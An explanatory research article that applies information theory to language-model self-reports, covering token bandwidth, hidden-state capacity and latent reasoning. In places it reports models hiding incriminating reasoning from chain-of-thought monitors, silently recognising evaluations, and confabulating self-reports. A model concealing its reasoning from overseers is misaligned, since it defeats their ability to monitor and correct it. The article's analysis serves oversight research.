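# Verbal self-reports of language models as lossy compression of their hidden states

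## From hidden state to token, and what lossy compression means

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Nearly all current ones are transformers, a design from 2017 that computes with long lists of numbers and produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. When someone asks a model what it is working on, how sure it is, or whether it suspects it is being tested, the answer is a verbal self-report, meaning ordinary output text about the numbers inside the model. AI safety researchers want these reports because people cannot read the numbers directly, and a model might compute something that never appears in the rest of its output.

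A language model's self-report is usually much smaller than the hidden state it describes. The hidden state consists of thousands of numbers at every position in the text, while the report may be a single sentence, so the report has to leave most of the original out. The branch of information theory that studies this is lossy compression, which Claude Shannon founded in the mid-twentieth century and which engineers use to shrink photographs and sound recordings. It gives the minimum number of bits needed once someone has decided which errors are tolerable. Treating a self-report as lossy compression makes it possible to calculate how much the report could have contained and to debate what it should keep, but does not settle whether the report is honest.

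### One generation step

The model first splits the text into tokens and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines the residual stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in. The paper describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. Within a layer, attention copies information from earlier positions into the current one, and then a small network called an MLP processes each position separately. The stream is hundreds of numbers wide in small models and can be tens of thousands wide in large ones.

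A hidden state, or activation, is the content of that stream at one layer and one position. It is called "hidden" because it is not visible from outside the model (Quanta Magazine, 2025).

After the last layer the model multiplies the final hidden state by an output matrix that has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The result is a score for each token. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. In the notation of Liu, Min and Cheng (2026), in *Latent Thoughts Tuning*, the whole operation is

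$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_u h_t),$$

where $h_t$ is the final hidden state and $W_u$ the output matrix. With a toy vocabulary of three tokens and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come out at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The software then samples one token at random with those probabilities (or, in "greedy" decoding, takes the most probable one). The model looks up the chosen token's embedding, appends it to the sequence and runs again. *Tyler* (2026) writes this as $x_{t+1} = [x_t; \mathrm{emb}(a_t)]$, where $a_t$ is the chosen token. The embedding is the same vector whether the token had a probability of 0.67 or 0.09, so it contains no information about how probable the token was.

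The model does keep something else between steps. At each layer, attention uses two vectors for every earlier token: a key, which helps determine how strongly later positions attend to that token, and a value, which holds what they copy from it. The key-value cache stores these so that the software need not recompute them. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, proved that keys and values are fixed functions of the residual stream, so the cache holds no information that the stream lacks. In six models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters they removed the cache, recomputed everything, and got the same tokens under greedy decoding. For one of those models, Gemma 3-4B, the cache takes 136 kilobytes per token and a single residual vector takes 5. (Some layers attend only to a sliding window of recent text, and there the keys also require a position index.)

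The cache is therefore not a second store to add to the first when counting bits. It matters because a model asked what it was computing three sentences earlier can attend to internal vectors from that point as well as to the words it wrote there, while the reader of its answer gets only words.

### The bandwidth claim

The observation that started the present discussion comes from *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of AI development that appeared in April 2025. A technical box in the entry for March 2027 points out a one-way limit in attention. Later positions can read the internal vectors of earlier positions, but information cannot pass from later layers back to earlier ones. A result that first appears at layer 60 is available to the layers above it at later positions. The only way for it to reach layer 1 is as a token. Any chain of reasoning with more serial steps than the model has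 layers must therefore pass through tokens, and the scenario gives the size of the passage. With a vocabulary of about 100,000, each token carries at most

$$\log_2(100{,}000) = 16.6 \text{ bits},$$

about the size of one 16-bit floating-point number. The residual stream holds thousands of such numbers.

AI 2027 compares the model to a person with short-term memory loss who has to write everything down to make progress on a problem. Feeding the vector itself back to the early layers, which the scenario calls neuralese recurrence, might transmit over 1,000 times more information per step. It would also make oversight harder, because researchers can read written notes but mostly cannot read vectors. In the scenario, they have to "ask the model to translate and summarize its thoughts", which is a self-report, or puzzle over the vectors with limited tools. This was a forecast. AI 2027 reports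 no known use of the technique in a leading company's frontier models at the time, and allows that the first AIs to automate AI research might still reason in mostly faithful English.

As a ceiling, the arithmetic holds. Liu (2026), in *Beyond tokens*, a survey of systems in which models exchange vectors in place of text, restates it as a chain of inequalities,

$$I(h; y) \le H(y) \le \log_2 |\mathcal{V}|,$$

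where $h$ is the hidden state, $y$ the sampled token and $|\mathcal{V}|$ the size of the vocabulary. In words: a token cannot reveal more about the state than the token itself contains, and it cannot contain more than the logarithm of the number of possible tokens. Liu puts the ceiling at 15 to 17 bits and the raw capacity of a vector of 4,096 or more 32-bit numbers at over 40,000 bits, which is cautious, since 4,096 times 32 is 131,072. A bigger vocabulary hardly helps. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) gives about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 150,000, so half as many tokens again buy roughly 0.6 of a bit.

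The comparison is imprecise, though, because it sets the storage space of a vector against the information in a token. We would have to measure how much of that space a model uses and how far real tokens fall short of their maximum. A report can also have many tokens. At that maximum, 16.6 bits each, just under 3,950 tokens, or several pages of text, would match the raw storage of the 4,096 16-bit numbers for one layer at one position.

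Whether the lost information is worth having is also debatable. The essay *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* divides the loss into two stages: the model compresses its state into a distribution over tokens, and sampling then discards the distribution. In the toy example above, someone who sees only the first token does not learn that the runner-up had a probability of 0.24. One counter-argument in the essay is that the vocabulary may divide the vector space into just the regions that matter, which would make the remaining detail superfluous. Another is that the bottleneck may even help, because it leaves the early layers free to specialise. The essay's reply, which paraphrases the researcher Eric Drexler, is that it would be strange if the best language for machines built on vectors consisted of tokens that stand for speech sounds.

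That dispute is about what information is necessary for a model to reason well. The argument that the lost information is superfluous is weaker for reports, because the distinctions that suffice for choosing the next word may not include the ones an overseer cares about. For example, a model can write the same polite sentence whether or not its hidden state represents the conversation as a test.

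### A photograph over the telephone

Suppose one person holds a photograph and another, at the far end of a telephone line, has to draw it. The photographs come from a *source*, say an album of eight, together with the probability that each one comes up. *Entropy* is the average number of bits needed to specify which photograph it is:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x).$$

If all eight possibilities are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits, the information in three yes-or-no answers. If one comes up half the time and the other seven are equally likely, the entropy drops to 2.4 bits, because the listener can often guess correctly.

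The caller, who turns the photograph into words, is the *encoder*. The listener, who turns the words into a drawing, is the *decoder*. The *rate* is the number of bits the description uses. *Mutual information* is the average number of bits the description $Y$ reveals about the photograph $X$. It equals the uncertainty before the call minus the uncertainty left after it, or $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$. Suppose four of the eight equally likely photographs show a beach and four show a city. A caller who conveys only "beach" or "city" reduces the listener's uncertainty from 3 bits to 2, so the mutual information is 1 bit, even if the caller uses forty words to convey it.

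The *distortion measure* is a rule that assigns a penalty to each difference between the photograph and the drawing. Somebody has to choose this rule, because the mathematics does not supply it. A framer needs only the proportions of the picture, while a police officer looking for a car needs the number plate and can do without the sky. The same telephone call can therefore be excellent by one rule and useless by another.

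With a source and a distortion measure fixed, the *rate-distortion function* gives the fewest bits that keep the average distortion at or below a chosen level $D$:

$$R(D) = \min_{p(\hat{x} \mid x)\,:\;\mathbb{E}[d(X,\hat{X})] \le D} I(X; \hat{X}).$$

Here $X$ is the original, $\hat{X}$ is the decoder's reconstruction, and $d$ is the distortion measure. The minimum is over every way of mapping originals to reconstructions, including random ones. Shannon proved that no code can go below this minimum, and that codes which encode many items together can come arbitrarily close to it.

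Suppose the listener only needs to know whether each photograph in the album shows a beach or a city, and each mistake counts as 1. Avoiding all mistakes takes 1 bit per photograph. If the listener accepts being wrong 11 per cent of the time, half a bit per photograph is enough, provided the caller describes a long run of photographs at once. If the listener accepts being wrong 50 per cent of the time, the caller doesn't need to send anything, because the listener can do as well by guessing.

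The same theory covers communication between minds. Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman (2025), in *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning*, treat a sender's beliefs as the original and the receiver's beliefs as the compressed copy. They use the function in reverse, to find the lowest distortion at a given rate, and simulate generations of learners who each see a little evidence and pass on a belief through the best possible channel. In a simplified version with a middling rate, that channel delivered some beliefs intact with high probability and others almost never. Receivers hardly ever ended up with certain beliefs, whatever the sender had believed. After twenty generations, learners who received only two or three bits from their predecessors did worse than learners who received none.

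These are idealised learners with a small, fixed set of possible beliefs, and the numbers are specific to that set-up. But the gaps come from minimising *average* distortion when bits are scarce, not from a careless or dishonest sender. Even an encoder that does this perfectly may drop the same item every time.

For a language model, the original is a hidden state, the encoder is whatever writes the report, and the decoder is the reader, who may be a person or another program. If the decoder's output is itself a vector, researchers commonly measure distortion by squared error and quote the result as the *fraction of variance explained*, or FVE. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, define it as

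$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2},$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ the mean of all the hidden states. An FVE of 1 is perfect. An FVE of 0 is no better than guessing the mean every time, and a reconstruction worse than that scores below zero. If the total variance is 100 and the squared error averages 30, the FVE is 0.7. This does not mean that 70 per cent of the facts in the hidden state survived, because squared error counts distance between vectors and has no notion of a fact.

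### Self-reports, chains of thought and descriptions

A reader can learn about a hidden state from three kinds of text, which are easy to confuse because they all tend to be fluent prose about what a model is "thinking".

A model writes a self-report as ordinary output, usually because someone asked, using the generation step above. Nothing in that step forces the report to depend on the state it is meant to describe. The model could construct a plausible account of its reasoning from the transcript alone, much as an outsider would.

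A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares it to the working one writes down for a hard maths problem, since a model can do only so much in one pass through its layers, so it writes down an intermediate result and feeds that back in. The text is therefore part of the computation. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper with authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, argues that overseers can check this text for an intent to misbehave, but calls the method imperfect and possibly fragile. There is some evidence of this fragility in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports that the model controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information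 in it.

A separate trained model produces a description by taking the hidden state as input and writing out what the vector contains, without asking the original model anything. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, which turn an activation into text and back, work this way, as do "activation oracles", models that answer questions about an activation. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, such descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being evaluated in cases where its output did not mention this. The researchers had no ground truth to check this against and could show only that the descriptions mentioned evaluation more often on test transcripts than on real traffic.

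A description of a hidden state can contain something that the model's own text leaves out. Most measurements of how much of a hidden state a text preserves concern descriptions, and they do not carry over to self-reports. A high score for a description shows that text can preserve much of a hidden state when the writer is trained for that task, but it does not show whether the model would include the same content in its answer when asked.

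A latent-reasoning model passes vectors instead of sampled text from one reasoning step to the next. In Coconut, a 2024 design that Liu and colleagues use as a baseline, the last hidden state becomes the next input. The user sees only the tokens that the model eventually writes, so there is no chain of thought to read for those steps. The remaining sources of information about them are descriptions, which require access to the activations, and self-reports, which are all that an ordinary user can get.

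People began arguing about how close current systems are to this in September 2026, when *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built Astra with a technique called recurrent depth. Hashim quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". In the Astral Codex Ten essay *The Specter Of Neuralese*, a co-author of the 2025 scenario writes in the opening heading that neuralese recurrence has arrived, then asks whether Astra's technique is really the same thing.

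OpenAI's Astra probably applies the same layers several times before each token, according to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, so the loop runs through depth and does not carry a vector from one position to the next. Raschka, who writes on machine learning, says that reusing layers does not by itself suppress the chain of thought, since it adds hidden computation before each token just as extra ordinary layers would. But a model that does more computation in each pass may need fewer written steps. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has said the company is committed to keeping the chain of thought interpretable. If Astra has this design, its reasoning still passes through tokens of about 17 bits each, with more unwritten computation behind each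 one.

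## Counting the bits in a hidden state

A sampled token carries about 17 bits at most. Finding the matching figure for a hidden state is harder, because the answer depends on what counts as a difference between two states. The simplest figure is storage size. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that several of the experiments below use, has a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide and normally keeps each number in 16 bits. One state, at one layer and one position, therefore takes up

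$$4{,}096 \times 16 = 65{,}536 \text{ bits}.$$

This nominal count is an upper bound on the state's entropy. Storage of that size allows $2^{65{,}536}$ patterns, and the entropy would reach 65,536 bits only if the model produced all of them equally often, which no model does. The usual 16-bit format, bfloat16, uses eight of its bits for an exponent that covers magnitudes from about $10^{-38}$ to $10^{38}$, but real activations fall in a small part of that range. The numbers in a state are also correlated, with most of the variance in a few directions, so some of them are largely predictable from the rest.

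### Levels and tolerances

Mathematically the state is a list of real numbers, and a real number has no definite bit count. Saying which half of the interval from 0 to 1 a number lies in takes one bit, and saying which quarter takes two. Giving the number exactly may take infinitely many. If $X_\Delta$ is a quantity $X$ rounded to steps of size $\Delta$, then for small steps

$$H(X_\Delta) \approx h(X) - \log_2 \Delta,$$

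where $h(X)$, the differential entropy, depends on how spread out $X$ is but not on the step. Halving the step adds one bit per number, or 4,096 bits for the whole vector, and one can go on halving for ever. The 16-bit format is one choice of step, but hardware designers chose it for speed and range. It says nothing about how fine a difference the model responds to.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tools Need Not Speak in Text*, give a formula that makes the tolerance explicit. They propose that search engines and other tools should hand their results to an AI agent as vectors instead of text, and they calculate how much $m$ such vectors could carry:

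$$C = m \, d_{\mathrm{eff}} \log_2 B.$$

Here $d_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is the number of effective coordinates, at most the full width, and $B$ is the number of distinguishable values in each. A vector with 4,096 effective coordinates and 16 values per coordinate has a capacity of 16,384 bits. With 1,000 effective coordinates, the capacity is 4,000 bits. The formula assumes that every combination of values can occur, so it gives a state's capacity, not how much information a real state contains.

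Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, derive a bound of the same shape. Suppose that every state lies within a distance $r$ of the origin, and that the model responds identically to any two inputs in the same cell of a grid with spacing $\varepsilon$. If the model always picks its most probable token, it cannot produce more outputs than it has distinguishable inputs, so a prompt of $m$ vectors, each $d$ numbers wide, can lead to at most

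$$\left(1 + \frac{2r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{dm}$$

different texts. The logarithm of that is $dm \log_2(1 + 2r/\varepsilon)$, again dimensions times the log of levels. What remains is to find $\varepsilon$ for real models.

### How far activations can be rounded

Engineers already run something close to the necessary experiment when they quantise a model to make it cheaper to run. They round its numbers to a few levels and check whether it still works. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, compares three versions of a 375-billion-parameter model that share the same 4-bit weights and differ only in the precision of their activations. With 4-bit activations, the mean score on three benchmarks fell by 0.74 points. With 8-bit activations, it changed by a negligible 0.07 points, and 16-bit activations caused no loss either.

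Other results at 4 bits are mixed. *ARCQuant* (2026) describes a method that adds extra channels to correct rounding errors. With 4-bit weights and activations, the method brought Qwen2.5-32B within a negligible margin of the 16-bit original. Cook, Guo and colleagues (2025) say in *Four Over Six* that the low precision of NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, generally degrades performance, and they point to larger rounding errors on larger values. NVFP4 actually uses 4.5 bits per number, because every block of sixteen numbers shares an 8-bit scale, so a state of 4,096 numbers takes 18,432 bits.

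However, a benchmark average is a loose standard, because it can stay the same while many individual answers change, and a distinction that matters to an overseer may never affect a benchmark. These schemes also usually round the numbers that enter each matrix multiplication and leave the running sum in the residual stream at higher precision.

von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, looked at the states themselves. The study ran models at full precision on prompts from a pool of 100,000 texts, stored the state at the last token of each prompt, rounded the stored numbers afterwards, and counted pairs of different prompts whose rounded states had become identical. For the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B there were 1,713 such pairs at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers, and none at 8. The rounding was crude. It used a single scale for each layer,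 set by the largest value in it, so one extreme number could stretch the sixteen levels far apart and push most ordinary numbers to zero. And because the model never ran on the rounded states, the experiment shows when two states become indistinguishable, which is a different matter from when the output changes.

By either test, 8 bits per number look ample and 4 look borderline, which puts the upper limit for this width at roughly 16,000 to 33,000 bits. The actual amount of information may be much lower, because a number can need 4 bits of storage but contain far less than 4 bits of information.

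### Features that share dimensions

The effective dimensions are also hard to count, because networks do not reserve one coordinate for each concept. Researchers describe a network's contents in terms of features, which are properties that the network represents as directions in the vector space, such as a passage being in French. A space of 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but it has many more that are nearly perpendicular. In superposition, a network uses these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than it has dimensions, which causes only a little interference if few features are active at once.

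Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, treat the interference as distortion and measure how much compression it buys. They first train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks each activation into a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They then compute each feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation strength over many samples, take the entropy of those shares, and exponentiate it:

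$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N},$$

where this $H$ uses natural logarithms and $N$ is the number of neurons in the layer. $F$ is an effective number of features. Four features with equal shares give $F = 4$, but if one feature takes 85 per cent and the other three take 5 per cent each, $F$ drops to 1.8. A ratio $\psi$ above 1 means that features must overlap. On toy models, where the researchers knew the right answer, the measure correlated with it at 0.94. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, superposition was highest in the early layers and then declined.

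$F$ counts features, so converting it to bits would require knowing how finely the strength of each feature matters and how often the features occur together. Superposition does not raise the capacity above $d_{\mathrm{eff}} \log_2 B$, since overlapping features are only one way of using the same set of distinguishable vectors. But it does mean that some loss occurs before the model writes a report, because later layers read overlapping features with some error. A perfect description of the vector would include that error.

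### Cramming a text into one vector

A more direct approach is to put information into a vector and measure how much can be recovered. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) froze a language model and placed one trainable vector in front of a text, where a token's embedding would normally go. For each text, they started with a random vector and optimised it for up to 5,000 steps to make the model predict the text token by token. They counted a given length as a success if the model predicted more than 99 per cent of the tokens correctly, given the true preceding text each time.

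Llama-3.1-8B passed the reconstruction test on texts of up to 1,568 tokens, using a single vector. It succeeded partly because it can predict much English prose without the vector. The vector's own contribution is measured by the information gain, which is the number of bits needed to encode the text without the vector minus the number needed with it. A token to which the model gives a probability of one in eight takes $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, and the total for a text is the sum over its tokens.

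| Model | Numbers in vector | Nominal bits | Longest book text (tokens) | Gain, book text (bits) | Share of nominal | Gain, random words (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 12,288 | 80 | 396 | 3.2% | 501 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 32,768 | 160 | 793 | 2.4% | 1,108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 32,768 | 512 | 2,120 | 6.5% | 2,265 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 65,536 | 1,568 | 4,866 | 7.4% | 4,541 |

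For Llama-3.1-8B, the vector supplied about 4,900 bits, or about 7 per cent of the nominal count. With random dictionary words, the longest text the model could reproduce fell to 792 tokens, but the vector supplied almost the same number of bits. The model cannot guess random words, so each one takes up more of the vector's capacity. Fan fiction that appeared online after the models' release reached the same 1,568 tokens as the old books, so the model was probably not reciting from memory. The limit therefore seems to be a number of bits that stays about the same across different kinds of text.

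Storage size does not determine that limit. Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B have vectors of the same width, yet their gains on book text differ by a factor of 2.7. Some of the capacity goes unused because of redundancy. When Kuratov and colleagues started from different random vectors, they found solutions for the same text in quite different parts of the space, and each duplicate leaves one fewer vector to encode a new text.

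A cramming result is a lower bound, since a better optimiser might fit more text in. Meyer and colleagues compared their upper bound with the results of cramming experiments. They used one to five vectors, required the model to generate the whole text unaided, and found that the length it could reproduce grew in proportion to the number of vectors, as their formula predicts. In seven small models, the bound was between 8 and 20 times the measured rate. The ratio fell to between 4.6 and 10.8 when they replaced the ball of radius $r$ with an ellipsoid fitted to real states and allowed for some tokens occupying larger regions of the space than others. The true capacity therefore lies between two estimates that differ by up to about a factor of ten.

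Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, showed that the 99 per cent threshold hides a serious weakness. When Llama-3.1-8B had to generate the 1,568-token texts freely, without the true text to guide it, its accuracy averaged only 40 per cent. The few mistakes tended to come at the first or second token and derail everything after them. Their alternative method adds one token at a time and moves on only when the model reproduces the text perfectly. It still reached 1,438 tokens on average, with a gain of about 4,400 bits, so the capacity figure holds under the stricter test, though whether a crammed vector is useful for other purposes is a separate question.

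But the model could not use the vectors normally. Tarasov and colleagues crammed the opening of each multiple-choice question into a vector and put it before the same opening in plain text. Since the model still had the plain text, it should have done at least as well as before. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 62 to 41 per cent, where guessing gives 25. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test in which the model had to write out its answer, it scored near zero, although a random vector in the same place did little harm. Blocking attention to the crammed vector in the first several layers restored the HellaSwag score, but the model could then no longer recall the crammed text. The researchers conclude that the vector forces the model through a particular sequence of words rather than giving it content it can use flexibly.

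Cramming shows that a vector of this width can deliver several thousand bits to a model, but the 4,900-bit figure doesn't measure what a natural hidden state contains. The optimiser searches all possible input vectors, including ones that no text would produce, for one that has the desired effect. A natural state arises at some layer when the model processes real text, and nothing has tuned it to contain as much as possible. To find out how many bits it holds, we have to consider where they could have come from.

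### The text before the state sets the limit

A transformer's hidden state is a function of the weights and the preceding tokens. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, write it as $h_t(x)$, which depends only on $x_1, \ldots, x_t$ because attention never looks ahead. Sampling is random, but its results are tokens, and once the model has sampled a token that token is part of the preceding text. For someone who has the weights $\theta$ and the text $x$, no uncertainty about the state remains:

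$$H(h \mid x, \theta) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad H(h \mid \theta) \le H(x).$$

The hidden state cannot hold more bits than the text that produced it. After a ten-token prompt, that is at most 170 bits, although the vector takes up 65,536 bits of storage. Filling the vector would take nearly 4,000 tokens at the maximum of about 17 bits per token, and far more tokens of ordinary prose. The cramming results suggest that text from a book carries about 3 bits per token for Llama-3.1-8B, so filling the vector would take more than 20,000 tokens. Counting several layers together does not raise the limit, because the same text determines them all.

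The inequality does not determine whether the state keeps all the information in the text or loses most of it. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in an idealised setting, the state keeps all of it. The theorem is that a transformer with randomly initialised weights, trained for any finite number of gradient steps, is almost surely injective, meaning that every prompt produces a different last-token state.

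The proof takes two prompts and considers the squared distance between their final states as a function of the weights. Transformers consist of smooth operations, so this function is real-analytic, which means it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, where a random choice of weights has no chance of falling. The researchers exhibit one setting of the weights for which the two states differ, so the function is not zero everywhere. They then show that if the starting weights are drawn from a continuous distribution, gradient descent has no chance of moving them into such a set. In their tests, they compared about five billion pairs of prompts per model and found no two identical states. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the theorem from the final state to the probabilities that the model assigns to the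 next token. If the extension holds, those probabilities still contain the whole prompt, in principle, until sampling reduces them to one token.

The theorem applies to real numbers, but computers store numbers with finite precision. In Llama-3.1-8B, a last-token state stored at 16-bit precision can take at most $2^{65{,}536}$ values. The model accepts about 128,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256, which allows more than $2^{2{,}000{,}000}$ prompts. Some very long prompts must therefore share a last-token state, although sampling is unlikely to find a pair.

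The text can also be recovered in practice, given enough vectors. Nikolaou and colleagues built SIPIT, an algorithm that works from the states at every position. It tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first state, fixes that token, and moves on to the next. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without error, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt. With a different search method, Słowikowski and Majewski recovered 97.5 per cent of ten-token prompts exactly. Their failures were mostly on common function words. The theorem implies that the text can in principle be recovered from the last state alone, but doing so efficiently remains an open problem.

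All this puts a report in an odd position. Let $R$ be any report on the state. For a reader with the weights and the text,

$$I(h; R \mid x, \theta) \le H(h \mid x, \theta) = 0.$$

A report on a hidden state, however honest and detailed, adds no information in Shannon's sense for a reader who has the model's weights and the full token sequence, because that reader could run the model and obtain the state. (An exact copy requires the sequence to include any hidden instructions from the developer. It also requires the same arithmetic in the same order, since rounding makes sums depend slightly on the order of addition.) An ordinary user of a commercial model does not have the weights, so a report can still give that user information. Developers, who are among the people who most want such reports, have both the weights and the token sequence.

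### Usable information

The argument is valid, but Shannon's measure assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. The same reasoning implies that the prime factors of a 600-digit number add nothing for someone who has the number, and that the answer to a maths problem adds nothing for someone who has the question.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a version for limited readers. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of prediction rules that the reader is able to apply, and let $f[X](Y)$ be the probability that a rule $f$ gives to the true value $Y$ after seeing $X$. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the average cost in bits under the best rule available, and usable information is the reduction in that cost:

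$$H_{\mathcal{F}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\right], \qquad I_{\mathcal{F}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{F}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{F}}(Y \mid X).$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ means the reader sees nothing. If $\mathcal{F}$ contains every possible rule, this quantity is ordinary mutual information. Otherwise, processing a message can increase the information a reader gets from it, which is impossible in Shannon's theory. For example, a reader who cannot break a cipher gets more information from a message once it has been decrypted.

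Suppose that half of a model's conversations are tests, that the model's state represents whether it is in one, and that an overseer wants to know what the state represents. Before reading anything, the overseer has 1 bit of uncertainty. If the transcript lets the overseer predict the answer with 80 per cent accuracy, 0.72 bits remain. If a report raises the accuracy to 95 per cent, 0.29 bits remain, so the report has added 0.43 bits of usable information. It still adds no Shannon information given the weights and the transcript, because the overseer could recompute all 4,096 numbers of the state from them. Recomputing the state wouldn't help the overseer, though, because nobody can tell the answer by looking at those numbers.

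On this definition, the gain in the cramming experiments measures usable information, with a single frozen model as the reader. That explains why vectors of equal width gave such different results for different models. To vary the reader, Tarasov and colleagues cut Qwen3-8B down to its first few layers, retrained it briefly, and crammed again. The model recovered 119 tokens from a vector with one layer, 625 with eight layers, and 774 with all 36, although the vector had the same number of dimensions each time.

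The definition also covers self-reports that a model composes from the transcript alone. Such a report has little usable information for a careful reader who could have drawn the same conclusions, though it may save a hurried reader some work. The definition doesn't capture the harm that false reports can do. Usable information never falls below zero, because the formula uses the best available rule, which ignores a worthless report. But a real overseer who believes a confabulation can end up worse off than one who never saw it.

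### Models that reason in vectors

The determinism argument applies even to latent-reasoning models, which do much of their computation in vectors that never become text. Suppose a Coconut-style model takes 50 vector steps between a question and its answer. At the width of Llama-3.1-8B, those vectors take up more than three million bits of storage. But each vector is a function of the weights, the question and any earlier vectors, so the weights and the question determine the whole chain. If the question has 100 tokens, the chain contains at most 1,700 bits of information.

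An ordinary chain of thought can contain more information in Shannon's sense than a series of recurrent vectors, because every sampled token adds a random choice that the question did not determine. The claim in the *AI 2027* scenario that recurrent vectors might carry over 1,000 times more information per step is therefore about bandwidth between the late and early layers, and does not mean that the model has 1,000 times more to report.

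Latent reasoning leaves less usable information in the transcript. A reader can check the intermediate results in fifty written steps but not in fifty vectors, so the same report is more useful when the reasoning was latent. Recomputing a latent chain may also be less reliable, because a small rounding difference passes into the next vector and can grow, whereas in ordinary generation the recorded tokens determine the input to every step.

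The determinism argument fails if the computation uses something that the reader lacks. One example is a design that adds random noise to its vectors, unless someone saves the noise. Another is the system that Liu, Zhou and colleagues built, which compresses each search result into a few vectors and gives the agent those instead of the text. To recompute the agent's state, an auditor would need either the vectors or both the original search results and the compressor's weights. If the operator has kept only the visible conversation, the state holds information that the conversation does not determine, and an accurate report of that information would tell the auditor something new even in Shannon's sense.

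## Counting the bits in a report

A report of $n$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $|\mathcal{V}|$ can take at most $|\mathcal{V}|^n$ different forms, so it holds at most $n \log_2 |\mathcal{V}|$ bits. Alibaba's open Qwen models have a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, so each token holds at most 17.2 bits. A text reaches that maximum only if every token is equally likely at every step, which would make it gibberish. After "the capital of France is", nearly all the probability falls on one word, so that word adds almost no information.

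### Most tokens are nearly certain

Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured how predictable human writing is. They gave language models real text and recorded the code length of each next token, which is the number of bits needed to encode it. The average code length is an upper bound on the entropy. For web text, this average was still falling after 10,000 characters of context, and a growing share of tokens became almost perfectly predictable. For poetry, it was higher and seemed to level off. The entropy per token of English therefore depends on the genre and on how much the reader has already seen. The 3 bits per token that the cramming experiments implied for book text is a reasonable round number.

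Text that models write is often more predictable than that. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, express entropy as a branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens. A branching factor of 8 corresponds to 3 bits. In the Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant divided the branching factor by 2 to 5, a loss of 1 to 2.3 bits per token. At the start of an answer it could fall from 12 to 1.2, or from 3.6 bits to 0.26. It usually fell further as the answer went on, although unexpected text in the middle could raise it again. (These figures leave out the least likely tokens at each step, which lowers them a little.)

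Reasoning models learn by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, yet many of the tokens they write carry almost no information. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected over a million tokens of reasoning from Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics. Just over half had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth had more than 0.672 (about 0.97 bits, if the unit is nats). The uncertain tokens tended to be words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose", where the reasoning could go in several directions, while the near-certain ones completed words, code or formulas. After the researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter base model by reinforcement learning, about 87 per cent of the positions in the most uncertain fifth were the same as before.

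Zhao, Land and colleagues (2026), in *Shorthand for Thought*, found a similar level in 115 million tokens of reasoning from QwQ-32B. Once a stock phrase such as "Let me reconsider" had begun, the rest of it was very predictable. The weighted average of the paper's figures for different kinds of token is about 1.24 bits per token, or 7 per cent of the ceiling. When Qwen3-30B-A3B predicted a sample of the same text, its uncertainty averaged about 1.9 bits.

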